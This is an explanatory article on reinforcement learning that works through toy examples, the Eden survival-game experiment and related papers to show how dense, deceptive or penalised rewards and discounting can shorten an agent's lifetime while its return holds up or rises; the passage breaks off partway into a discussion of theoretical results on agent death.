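# Misleading reward shaping: how a dense reward can shorten an agent's life while its return holds up or rises

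## What are reward, return, lifetime and reward shaping?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as high a numerical score as it can. Each instalment of the score is called a reward. A human designer usually writes the rule that fixes the rewards, and designers often add extra ones to make learning faster, a practice called reward shaping. If the added rewards are wrong, through a mistake or tampering, the agent may die sooner while its score holds up. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Eden*, altered some values of a frequent reward in a survival game, and agents' lifetimes fell quickly while their total reward fell only slightly. Other cases and simple arithmetic show that the score can even rise as lives get shorter.

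An invented creature can illustrate the terms. It lives on a line of squares, with a river five steps from where it starts and a berry bush two steps beyond the river. It starts with ten units of food and ten of water, the most it can hold. It loses one unit of each per step and dies when either runs out. Drinking refills its water, and eating berries refills its food. Eden works much like this, except that the agent there has to hunt for its meat. In both worlds, an agent that does nothing lives for a fixed number of steps, which is ten for the creature.

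### The learning loop and the return

At every step the creature is in some state, which might consist of its position and the levels of its two stores. It takes an action, such as moving, eating or drinking. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward and a new state, and the process repeats. If the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

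The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The rule usually gives each possible action a probability. For example, an agent standing in the river with two units of water left might drink nine times in ten. The agent learns by changing these probabilities.

An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends in a terminal state, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a state that leads only back to itself, with zero reward. For the creature, that state is death. Because the reward there is zero, dying carries no penalty unless the designer adds one. The creature loses only the reward it would have earned by living longer, so death barely lowers its return if that reward is small.

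The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. For an episode of T steps, with reward r₁ at the first step, r₂ at the second and so on, it is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

T is the agent's lifetime, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route scores better. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever.

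Discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, the expected length is about 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, it is about 10, and a reward 50 steps away is worth only about 0.5% of its undiscounted value. An agent trained with such a low γ has almost nothing to gain from a long life, even if its designer wants it to survive.

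### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the creature is 1 each time it eats or drinks and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only at rare events. Chen and colleagues use the same rule for the sparse reward in Eden. They also define a "very sparse" reward, which is a single fixed penalty at the end of the episode, and a dense reward, which gives every action a value that depends on the current state.

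Suppose the creature drinks at the river on step 6, eats at the bush on step 9, and then wanders off. Its water runs out at the end of step 16. Its lifetime is 16 steps and its return is 2, or 1.02 with a discount factor of 0.9.

An untrained agent will hardly ever do so well. It moves at random, and most of its episodes end at step 10 with a return of zero. Whether that matters depends on how the agent learns. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for a while, then makes the actions that preceded higher return more likely and those that preceded lower return less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method of this kind, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also removes the incentive to move the policy very far in any one round.

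OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on the basic form of the method, also describes the key idea as pushing probabilities up or down according to return. If a hundred random episodes all score zero, the method has no basis for changing those probabilities, even if one creature came within a step of the river while another walked the opposite way.

A dense reward can distinguish between the two creatures. Suppose each creature also earns 0.1 for every step that brings it nearer to the river or the bush. The creature that nearly reached the water now scores 0.4 and the other scores nothing, though both died on the same step. The designer has replaced the original reward r with r + F, where F is the shaping reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the purpose of intermediate rewards as giving more immediate feedback.

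*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a dense reward with a constant step penalty in a task where an agent must bring a crystal to a target orientation. One version of the agent received rewards that depended on the direction and size of each move. The other received −1 for every step, and both received 100 on reaching the target. Over five training runs, the version with the dense reward learned faster, but both reached the same performance by the end.

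The paper calls the experiment's reward of −1 at every step sparse, even though the agent receives it constantly. This fits the definition in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025), which takes the ordinary reward for a step, usually zero, as a base and defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that yield more than the base. When every step gives −1, the base is −1 and no transition yields more. The reward therefore doesn't help the agent distinguish one move from another, which is what would speed up learning.

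However, reward density does not reliably indicate how difficult a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal, and then blocked up to four of the unrewarded ones. Each blocked transition raised the density slightly, but agents exploring at random found the goal less often.

The timing of rewards mattered a good deal in a second test, where a team of agents had to cross laser beams to reach an exit. A one-off reward for each crossing made the agents learn much faster. Delaying that reward by one to four steps made the learned policies worse, even though the reward was just as dense. This suggests that the creature's extra rewards should come soon after the acts that keep it alive.

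Designers are still working out how dense a reward should be. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares dense, semi-sparse and sparse rewards for language models that plan trips, as well as a schedule that moves from dense to sparse during training. Sparse rewards can also work well on their own. *Foundations of Large Language Models* gives the example of training on human feedback, where rewards are very sparse but tend to be informative and accurate.

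The drawback of a dense reward is that it contains the designer's guesses about how to do the task. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends distance-based rewards as a reasonable answer to sparse rewards, but warns that they can bias the policy or create artificial local optima, which are behaviours that any small change makes worse even though a much better behaviour exists. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

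The creature's dense reward has a hole of just this kind. Between the river and the bush, every step in either direction brings it nearer to one of them. A creature that has never yet happened to eat or drink can pace back and forth there, earning 0.1 a step, until it dies. (Shaping rewards built from what mathematicians call a potential function are safe from this particular trap.)

### The proxy and the objective

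The designer's true objective is for the creature to live a long time. The reward the creature trains on, whether sparse or dense, is a proxy, a quantity used in place of the objective because it is easier to score or learn from. Eating and drinking are usually good signs that a creature will live, but they don't guarantee it.

Even the innocent-looking sparse reward shows the difference. Compare four ways the creature might behave, with a reward of 1 for each meal or drink and no shaping at all:

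| Behaviour | Lifetime | Return | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drinks once, eats once, wanders off | 16 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Walks to the river and drinks at every step | 10 | 5 | 2.42 |
| Shuttles between river and bush, drinking and eating in turn | no limit | no limit | 2.18 |

The creature that stands in the river and drinks starves at step 10, so it lives no longer than the one that does nothing, but its return is higher than that of the creature that lives to step 16. If rewards are added without discounting, the creature that shuttles between food and water eventually overtakes the other three, as the designer would hope. With a discount factor of 0.9 it never overtakes the one in the river, because five quick drinks followed by death are worth more than a meal or a drink every third step forever. None of the four behaviours is the best possible,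 but a learner that compared only these would, under discounting, choose to stay in the river.

Chen and colleagues call the altered reward in their experiment "deceptive". A deceptive reward is one whose increase leads learning away from the intended goal, so a designer who trusts it will be misled. The term doesn't imply that the agent is deceiving anyone, since the agent has access only to the numbers and not to the designer's intention. An agent that keeps drinking until it starves is doing what its training made more likely.

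### Reading a training chart

People who train agents mostly watch the return. Schulman and colleagues, for example, scored each run in their comparison of PPO variants by the average total reward of its last hundred episodes. Lifetime is a separate measurement that matches the return only under special rewards, such as 1 for each step survived and nothing else. Without discounting, the return is then the number of steps survived. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes more generally that any constant positive reward per step turns the task into one of lasting as long as possible.

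Common software records return and lifetime separately, and neither can be calculated from the other. The training log in Stable-Baselines3's *Logger*, part of a widely used library of learning algorithms, has one entry for mean episode reward and another for mean episode length. In the sample log for a PPO agent, the mean length is 200 in both training and evaluation, while the mean reward is −227 in training and −157 in evaluation.

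The log can also include a success rate, but only if the environment reports whether each episode succeeded. *Training Metrics*, the guide to RLinf, another training package, recommends success rate over return and calls it "the truest measure of task performance". It also cautions that RLinf's step-level reward, which the software divides by episode length, is hard to interpret as a measure of real performance.

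Episode length also needs care, because not every episode ends in death. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard toolkit for building environments, distinguishes termination, where the agent reaches a terminal state such as a robot's fall, from truncation, where an outside rule such as a time limit stops the run. After a death the agent should count no future reward, but after a truncation it should add an estimate of the reward it would have earned had the episode continued. Older versions of the toolkit reported both with a single signal, and programmers often treated them alike.

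If every episode stops at a 200-step cap, the mean length of 200 steps is only a lower bound on how long the agents would have lived. Two policies with very different chances of surviving past the cap will have the same mean length.

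## What did the experiment with a deliberately deceptive reward find?

In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues plotted lifetime and total reward separately. As the agents' lifetimes got shorter, their total reward fell only slightly, so anyone watching total reward alone would have had no strong reason to suspect that the agents were dying sooner.

### The world and its rules

Eden is a framework for building survival games, and the paper describes two of them. The simpler one, DayAndNight, has a map with pigs, trees and rivers. The agent's satiety and water fall over time. To eat, it has to find a pig, which runs away when the agent comes close, then kill it, pick up the meat and eat it. Getting water takes a similar series of actions at a river. At night the agent can't see as far unless it has made a wooden torch. The second game, FourSeason, adds seasons, weather and wolves that attack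 the agent, as well as coats and spears to help it cope.

Satiety and water usually have the same upper limit, which Chen and colleagues call the life-limit. An agent that does nothing lives for exactly that many steps. A higher life-limit makes the game easier, because the agent has more time to find its first pig before it starves.

The researchers made the game easier for the baseline agent. They cut the description of the game's state from 4,203 numbers to 78, which cover the agent's own condition, its backpack and the nearest objects. They also reduced the available actions to nine and automated many of the details. For example, the attack action targets the nearest prey, and the consume action uses meat or water depending on the agent's levels. As a result, even an untrained agent that picks actions at random probably eats and drinks now and then.

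### How agents fared under the ordinary rewards

Chen and colleagues first trained PPO agents on the three unaltered rewards: dense, sparse and very sparse. At a life-limit of 100, the choice of reward made little difference. At 150 the dense reward did better than the other two, and at 300 the three gave markedly different results. They concluded that a dense reward is usually a good choice for algorithms like PPO, especially at high life-limits, though their later results with the altered reward contradicted this expectation.

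The very sparse reward gives an agent little to learn from. Without discounting, every episode scores the same fixed penalty, however long the agent lived. Discounting makes a later death slightly better, but the difference is tiny when death is far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at step 300 lowers the return from the start of the episode by about 0.05, and one at step 600 lowers it by about 0.002. The penalty has a large effect on the return only in the agent's last hundred steps or so, when it may be too late to find a pig.

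Later work on Eden suggests how hard it is to learn from death alone. In *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original paper, used the game with a death penalty as the only reward. Their agent lived on a 40-by-40 map and could see only an 8-by-8 area of it. Their method first identified which quantities in the game affect which others, such as meat affecting satiety, and then trained the agent on intermediate goals in that causal order. Over eight trials, the agent learned faster and survived longer on average than agents trained with other methods, some of which relied on random exploration to discover useful goals. They did not repeat the test of the altered reward.

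### The altered reward

Chen and colleagues changed some values in the dense reward and called the result deceptive. They trained PPO agents on it at a life-limit of 300 and compared them with agents that had learned from the very sparse reward. The agents with the deceptive reward "fail to live long", although a dense reward would normally be expected to win this comparison easily. Their lifetimes began to drop quickly after a few episodes, while their total reward fell only slightly. The researchers concluded that designers must be careful with new reward functions.

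Their account leaves out much of what a reader would need to explain the result. They do not say which values they changed, by how much, or in which direction. They say that lifetime and total reward fell but give no figures for either, and they do not name the game the agents lived in.

The chart also lacks the most useful comparison, with agents trained on the intact dense reward. That reward differs from the deceptive one only in the altered values, so any gap between the two groups of agents would measure the effect of the alteration. The very sparse reward differs from the deceptive one in almost every respect, and its total can't be used for comparison because it is the same fixed penalty in every episode. Another chart does show results for the intact dense reward at a life-limit of 300, but comparing across charts is safe only if the two experiments were otherwise the same.

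The paper does not describe what the agents did, so the mechanism is a guess. One possibility is that the altered reward gave a little too much for water. Chen and colleagues remark elsewhere that killing pigs is harder than collecting water, so an agent might give up hunting and starve beside a river while still collecting reward, much as the creature on the line of squares did. Undervaluing either food or water would be enough, because an agent dies when its store of either runs out.

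### Was the algorithm "taking effect"?

Chen and colleagues took the small decrease in total reward as a sign that the algorithm, PPO, was "taking effect". They thought PPO was working but the reward was leading it the wrong way. This seems odd at first, because a working learning algorithm should increase the total reward.

The inference makes more sense if lifetime fell by a larger proportion than total reward, because the agents were then earning more per step. PPO also normally works with discounted rewards, whose sum can rise while the plain total falls. Suppose an agent at first earns 0.1 a step for 600 steps, and after training earns 0.19 a step for 300. Its lifetime halves and its total reward falls from 60 to 57, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its discounted return rises from about 10 to about 18. Chen and colleagues give no discount factor for the test, but Peng and colleagues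 used 0.99 for the survival task in Eden a year later. Such an agent would be learning successfully, and its chart would match what the researchers describe.

However, the same chart could come from an agent that had not found a better way to collect reward. Suppose the altered reward comes mainly from filling the backpack, so that an agent receives 0.2 for each of its first 300 steps and only 0.01 for each later step. An agent that lives for 600 steps collects 63, and one that dies at step 300 collects 60. The second agent's average per step is nearly double the first's, but only because it died before the steps that bring in little reward. A rise in per-step reward is therefore weak evidence that PPO was succeeding.

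Both examples also assume the total was positive, which the researchers do not state. A dense reward can include penalties, so the total could have been negative. If it went from −60 over 600 steps to −63 over 300, the algorithm was failing, because the agents' reward fell both per step and in total.

Unstable training is another possible explanation, since PPO agents can lose their skills even when the reward is unchanged. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. In the collapsed agents, most of the neurons in the last hidden layer had gone inactive. The agents could no longer tell states apart, so they chose actions almost at random. Making more passes over each batch of experience caused the collapse to happen sooner.

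An Eden agent in that condition would forget how to hunt and die sooner. But this poorly matches what happened in Eden. The collapses that Moalla and colleagues saw came late, after the agents had learned to play well, whereas lifetimes in Eden began to fall after a few episodes. Their agents' scores also collapsed, while the total reward in Eden barely changed. A collapse could leave the total nearly intact only if the altered reward gave almost as much for aimless behaviour as for purposeful behaviour.

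More recent work has not settled when to expect such collapses. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) links a loss of learning capacity in PPO to eventual collapse only in some settings. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers don't agree on why networks lose the ability to learn new things. They attribute the loss to the agent's actions becoming too uniform as the random variation in them shrinks. However, they tested this explanation on agents with continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, whereas Eden's simplified actions are a choice among nine options.

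Performance can be unstable without collapsing, and results in Eden were sometimes erratic. In experiments at life-limits of 50, 100 and 150, Chen and colleagues found that agents with higher limits lived longer but that their performance could be more volatile. They suggest that an agent with large stores can live for a long time while making poor decisions, so a long life is a less reliable sign of good decisions. The deceptive reward was tested at a limit of 300, where this problem should be worse. However, lifetimes were also volatile at a limit of 50 in another of their experiments. They attribute this to the agent tracking only the nearest pig, whose recorded position jumps whenever a different pig becomes the nearest.

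The altered reward is still the most likely cause of the shorter lives. The comparison agents used the same algorithm and the same life-limit, with a reward that offers very little guidance, and the researchers single out the deceptive reward's agents as failing to live long. But the comparison can't show whether those agents were getting better at earning the altered reward or just getting worse at the game. A record of their actions at each step would help distinguish the two.

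### How early did the agents die?

An idle agent at this life limit survives for 300 steps. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the misled agents survived for more or fewer steps than that, which depends partly on the game they were playing.

In DayAndNight, an agent probably can't die sooner than an idle one, which lasts 300 steps. The pigs never attack, and hunger and thirst grow with time, so eating and drinking can only delay death. Unless some action drains the agent's stores faster, a deceptive reward could at most cancel the benefit of eating and drinking. The same was true for the creature that stood drinking in the river.

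FourSeason is more dangerous because wolves can kill an agent that still has plenty of food and water. A reward that drew agents towards wolves, or discouraged them from making a spear, could shorten their lives to well under 300 steps. Even an idle agent might not last 300 steps if a wolf found it.

If lifetimes began to fall after only a few episodes, the agents had had little time to learn anything. Much of the life they lost must then have come from food and water they had been finding more or less by chance, which would mean that training on the altered reward left them worse at surviving than when they started.

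### Trouble with the unaltered reward

The deceptive reward was meant to mislead agents, but Chen and colleagues suspected that their ordinary dense reward had sometimes done so too. They came to suspect this in separate experiments, also with a life-limit of 300, that gave agents more control over their actions. Some agents could choose which of several pigs to attack, others could decide what to collect, pick up or consume, and one group could make all of these choices.

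With the dense reward, most of these agents performed reasonably well, except the group that could choose what to pick up and the group that could make every choice. The researchers suggest that their handcrafted reward may have led these two groups into a poor local optimum.

They also suggest a simpler explanation for poor results, that the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially as agents get more choices. This could well explain the results of the group with every choice. It is less convincing for the group that could choose only between picking up meat, water and wood, where the reward is a more plausible explanation. If agents were rewarded for picking up wood, for instance, one with free choice might gather far more than it needed for a torch.

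Extra freedom had a different effect under the sparse reward, which agents receive only for consuming meat or water. Agents that could choose what to collect did much better than the others. Normally the collect action divides the agent's effort between water and the wood it needs for a torch. The researchers think these agents could ignore torches and concentrate on meat and water. They call this a local optimum as well, though here it helped. Leaving one of the game's survival tasks out of the reward did no harm, because the agents could apparently manage without a torch in these experiments.

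A dense reward can track survival much more closely if it depends on the agent's condition. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes ForageWorld, a later survival game in which an agent earns a positive reward only while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half of their maximum. This reward correlates strongly with survival time. Under such a rule, the creature in the river would have earned nothing for any of its five drinks, because its food was already at half when it arrived.

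## How can an agent's return rise while its life gets shorter?

The creature that stood drinking in the river died after 10 steps with a return of 5, while the one that drank once, ate once and wandered off lived for 16 steps and had a return of 2. The first creature's return was higher because its average reward per step was four times as large (0.5 compared with 0.125), while the second creature lived only 1.6 times as long.

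### Lifetime and per-step reward

Without discounting, the return is the product of two quantities:

return = lifetime × per-step reward

If all rewards are positive, the return rises whenever per-step reward grows by a larger factor than lifetime shrinks. An agent whose lifetime halves has to more than double its per-step reward to raise its return. If its per-step reward grows but doesn't double, the return falls by a smaller proportion than the lifetime. If rewards can be negative, an early death can give the highest return available.

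As a hypothetical example of what a chart like the one from Eden might imply, suppose an agent's lifetime halves and its return falls by 10%. Its average reward per step must then have grown by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The real factor in Eden is unknown.

The range of the per-step reward limits how much of its lifetime an agent can lose while its return rises. If every step gives a reward between 1 and 2, the return can't rise unless the agent keeps more than half of its lifetime. If the reward can be anything from 0.01 to 1, the return could rise even if the agent lost nearly 99% of its lifetime. If every step gives the same positive reward, the return can't rise when the lifetime falls.

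The equation also holds for averages over many episodes, but only if per-step reward is total reward divided by total steps. Suppose one episode lasts 10 steps and earns 10, and another lasts 90 steps and earns 270. The mean lifetime is 50 and the mean return is 140, so per-step reward is 2.8. Averaging the two episodes' per-step rewards, 1 and 3, gives 2, which would wrongly imply a mean return of 100.

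### A constant chance of death

A simple model shows when living dangerously pays. Suppose an agent earns the same reward r at every step and has the same probability h of dying at every step. This probability is the hazard. The agent always collects the first reward. It collects the second with probability 1 − h, because it has to survive the first step, and the third with probability (1 − h)². Its expected return is therefore

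r + r(1 − h) + r(1 − h)² + … = r/h

Setting r to 1 counts steps instead of reward, so the expected lifetime is 1/h.

Suppose a careful policy earns 1 per step and has a 0.01 chance of dying at each step, so on average it lives for 100 steps and earns 100. A reckless policy earns 3 per step but has a 0.02 chance of dying, so on average it lives for 50 steps and earns 150. An algorithm that maximises return will choose the reckless policy, even if the designer wanted the agent to live long. The careful policy would have the higher return only if the reckless one earned less than 2 per step.

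It would be hard to tell from a few episodes which policy was safer, because the time of death is random. If each policy plays one episode, the reckless agent outlives the careful one about a third of the time.

### Why short-sighted learners accept danger more cheaply

Discounting makes the reckless policy look even better, because it works like an extra 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that this equivalence holds for any policy.

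An agent that faces a real hazard and also has a discount factor is in effect exposed to both risks. It gets through a step with probability γ(1 − h), so its expected discounted return is

r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

The table applies this formula to the two policies. The fourth column gives the reward per step, as a multiple of the careful policy's, at which a policy that doubles the hazard from 0.01 to 0.02 matches the careful policy's return. The last column gives the average lifetime at which a policy with exactly double the reward per step would match that return.

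| Discount factor | Careful policy's return | Reckless policy's return | Pay needed for double the hazard | Break-even lifetime at double pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 2.00 times | 50 steps |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 143.0 | 1.91 times | 48 steps |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100.7 | 1.50 times | 33 steps |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 25.4 | 1.08 times | 8 steps |

A short-sighted agent, meaning one with a low discount factor, needs less extra reward to accept danger because it values later reward less. Doubling the hazard adds a 1% chance at each step of losing all later reward. Without discounting, the careful agent's later reward is worth 100, so the added risk creates an expected loss of 1 per step, and its reward per step has to double to make up for it. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 50 and the expected loss is 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 8, and an increase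 of 0.08 per step is enough.

Sometimes an agent is right to accept a shorter life for a higher return. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) treats endings that don't depend on what the agent does, such as someone shutting down a robot or bad weather causing an engine to fail, as a natural reason for discounting. If a robot really has a 10% chance of being shut down at every step, it makes sense for it to double a much smaller risk in exchange for 8% more reward.

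However, designers often choose a low discount factor because it makes training work better. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, note that 0.99 is the most common choice for a popular set of simulated robot tasks, although the evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps. At 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away count for very little. They report that raising the discount factor to 0.999 rarely works well, possibly because the estimates of return become noisier. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) describes PPO experiments in which the best discount factor for estimating returns was always below 1, even though the goal was to maximise the undiscounted return.

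Both papers point out that practitioners usually judge agents by the undiscounted return, which can fall while the discounted return rises. This would happen here if the reckless policy earned 1.8 per step instead of 3. Switching from the careful policy to the reckless one would then lower the undiscounted return from 100 to 90 but raise the discounted return, with γ = 0.99, from 50.3 to 60.4.

Most policy-gradient programs don't maximise the discounted return exactly. As Tang and colleagues explain, they usually leave out a factor that would make later steps in an episode count for less in training. The agent still looks only a limited distance ahead from each step, but it learns as much from step 500 as from step 5. This doesn't affect the comparison of the careful and reckless policies, because every step of their lives is alike.

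### Hunger and distant rewards

A constant hazard models death by wolves better than death by hunger. In Eden, an agent with a life-limit of 300 and full stores can stop hunting and live for another 300 steps, if it keeps drinking and nothing attacks it. Suppose that hunting would keep it alive forever at the same reward per step. With γ = 0.99, rewards after step 300 make up only about 5% of its discounted return, so giving up hunting is the better choice once doing so raises the reward per step by about 5%. Without discounting, no finite increase in reward per step would make up for the shorter life.

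A short-sighted agent doesn't always choose the more dangerous option. Fedus and colleagues built a small test world called Pathworld, where the agent chooses once between several paths. The first path is 1 step long and gives a reward of 1 at the end, the second is 4 steps long and gives 2, the third is 9 steps long and gives 3, and so on. The agent may die on the way, and its risk of death varies between episodes, averaging roughly 5% per step.

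If there are enough paths, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will choose the second and survive to collect its reward about 83% of the time. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will choose the seventh, which is 49 steps long, and survive only about 29% of the time. The more far-sighted agent takes the greater risk because the danger comes before the reward. It also takes more risk than the reward justifies, since the fourth and fifth paths have the highest expected reward once the hazard is taken into account.

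A short-sighted agent gives little weight to later harm, so it readily risks that harm for an immediate reward. This applies to the creature in the river, which gets a reward for every drink but doesn't starve until step 10.

### How much does a penalty for dying help?

A designer might try to discourage the reckless policy by adding a fixed penalty for death. Without discounting, this can't change which policy has the higher return. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the careful policy's return from 100 to −900 and the reckless policy's from 150 to −850, so the reckless policy's return is still 50 higher.

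Discounting gives the penalty a small effect. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 lowers the careful policy's expected return by 0.50 and the reckless policy's by 0.67. The difference is so small that the penalty would have to be about 300, or 300 times what the careful policy earns per step, to make the careful policy the better choice.

The very sparse reward in Eden relies on this effect alone. For an agent that would die at step 300, living one step longer improves the return, measured from the start of the episode, by only about 0.0005 times the penalty. So small a change is hard for a learner to detect among the random differences between episodes.

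Chen and colleagues found that PPO agents could still "imperfectly finish the task" with the very sparse reward, and that they did better than PPO agents that also received bonuses for exploring. Because the penalty matters most close to death, an agent may at least learn to avoid mistakes that would kill it soon.

A penalty is harder to get right when death comes long after the mistake that caused it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, studied penalties in worlds where an agent can avoid failure forever if it acts correctly. They separate states where the agent can still avoid failure from states where failure is inevitable, even if it hasn't happened yet. A creature too far from the river to reach it before its water runs out is in the second group, although it may have several steps left to live.

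A large enough finite penalty provably makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can, if there is an upper limit on how long the agent can last once failure is inevitable. The required penalty grows by a factor of 1/γ for each extra step in that limit, where γ is the discount factor. A limit of 300 steps multiplies the penalty by about 20 when γ = 0.99 and by about 50 trillion when γ = 0.9.

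In theory, a penalty larger than necessary does no harm, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can lead to poor exploration or unstable calculations. Their guarantee also doesn't apply to the choice between the careful and reckless policies, because neither can avoid death forever.

### Three explanations for the same chart

An agent whose lifetime falls sharply while its return holds up may have found the best policy for the proxy reward, as in the reckless policy example. It may instead be stuck in a local optimum that it reached by following early rewards, or its learning may have failed. All three cases can produce the same chart, but the short-lived policy is the best way to earn the proxy reward only in the first.

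*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a tool for teaching reinforcement learning. It illustrates the difference between the best policy and a local optimum with a small world where falling into a pit ends the episode. The user can change the reward for falling in and see what the agent learns. If that reward is more than 7.774, the best policy is to go straight to the nearest pit. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to do this in all ten training runs, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the agent's learning.

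With a reward of 5, the agent also learned to seek out a pit, but this time the shortcut was a mistake, because a different policy would have earned more. Jumping into the pit looks the same in both cases, but the tool can tell them apart because the world is small enough for it to calculate the best policy and compare it with the one the agent learned.

Early rewards can also trap an agent in larger games. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) tested agents on "deceptive games", whose rewards are designed to lead away from the best policy. For example, an action might earn some reward early on but keep the agent from exploring further. The best policy still earns the most reward in these games, so an agent that falls into the trap scores badly. Chen and colleagues also call their altered reward deceptive, but their results don't show whether the agent would have earned more of it by living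 longer.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) describes a similar trap caused by mistaken rewards. Its agents received rewards from a vision-language model, an AI system that can judge whether an image matches a written instruction. Some of these rewards were false positives, given to agents that hadn't done what the instruction asked. Agents with false positive rewards more often ended up in dead ends, such as falling off cliffs. A falling agent could still be close enough to the intended spot to earn the reward. Agents also got stuck in local optima near where they started, and an added exploration bonus didn't get them out.

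Failed learning is different because the agent may lose a policy that earned more of the same reward. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes one way this can happen in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the return from each action. Once the agent learns to avoid a fatal state, it stops gathering experience of it. Examples of the disaster become a tiny share of the training data, the network forgets them, and the agent makes the same fatal mistake again. This happened even in a simple test world with only two actions. A larger penalty for death doesn't solve the problem, because the network forgets the penalty along with the disaster.

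This kind of forgetting would normally lower both the return and the lifetime. But the return could hold up if most of the reward comes early in an episode, as in the earlier example of an agent that earns reward mainly by filling its backpack.

A designer could tell the three explanations apart by comparing policies' discounted returns under the reward and discount factor used in training. Suppose an agent starts with the careful policy, which has a discounted return of 50.3 at γ = 0.99, and ends with a short-lived one. If the new policy scores 40, the agent has become worse at earning the proxy reward, and learning has failed. If it scores 60.4, the agent has improved, but the policy could still be a local optimum. A policy with the careful agent's hazard and a reward of 1.5 per step would score 75.4, and the agent might never have found it.

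In a game as large as Eden, a designer can't calculate the best policy, only compare known ones. Finding a longer-lived policy with a higher score would prove that the short-lived policy isn't the best, but a better policy could still exist even if no one has found it.

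## Why can a step penalty make early death the best choice?

The careful and reckless agents earned a positive reward at every step, so both lost future rewards by dying. Many designers instead use a step penalty, a fixed negative reward for each step, to make an agent finish its task quickly. An agent under a step penalty can gain by dying, because it then receives zero instead of the penalty at every later step.

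### Adding a constant to every reward

A step penalty adds the same negative number, c, to the reward at every step. Without discounting, the effect on the return depends only on how long the agent lives:

new return = old return + c × lifetime

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If lengths differ, a negative c favours shorter episodes and a positive c favours longer ones.

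The table compares the creature's four behaviours on the line of squares, first with the original reward of 1 for each meal or drink, then with a penalty of 0.4 per step, and then with a bonus of 0.6 per step.

| Behaviour | Lifetime | Original return | With a penalty of 0.4 | With a bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | 0 | −4 | 6 |
| Drinks once, eats once, wanders off | 16 | 2 | −4.4 | 11.6 |
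| Walks to the river and drinks at every step | 10 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Shuttles between river and bush | no limit | rises without limit | falls without limit | rises without limit |

The shuttling creature eats or drinks every third step, so every three steps it receives a reward of 1 and penalties totaling 1.2. Because it lives forever, its return keeps falling by 0.2 every three steps. A designer who added this penalty to hurry the creature would have made starvation the better choice.

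Discounting weakens the effect because penalties far in the future count for little. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same penalty gives the shuttling creature a return of about −1.8 and the idle one −2.6, so shuttling is still better. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.6 per step for doing nothing to be better.

### Death as a state with zero reward

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved results of this kind for idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected return. They defined death as the point after which an agent observes nothing, receives no reward and takes no action. In their model, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is its chance of dying on that step. If they add up to 0.98, for example, that chance is 2%.

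This model includes no reward for being dead, but their Theorem 5 shows that the agent acts as if that reward were zero. They prove this by constructing a second world where the missing 2% is the probability of entering a permanent state with zero reward. Since time in that state adds nothing to the expected return, each policy's expected return is the same in both worlds, and so is the best policy.

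The next two theorems concern an agent that knows exactly how its world works, including all the probabilities. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the agent always has at least one action whose expected return isn't zero. An action that is certain to kill the agent at once has an expected return of zero.

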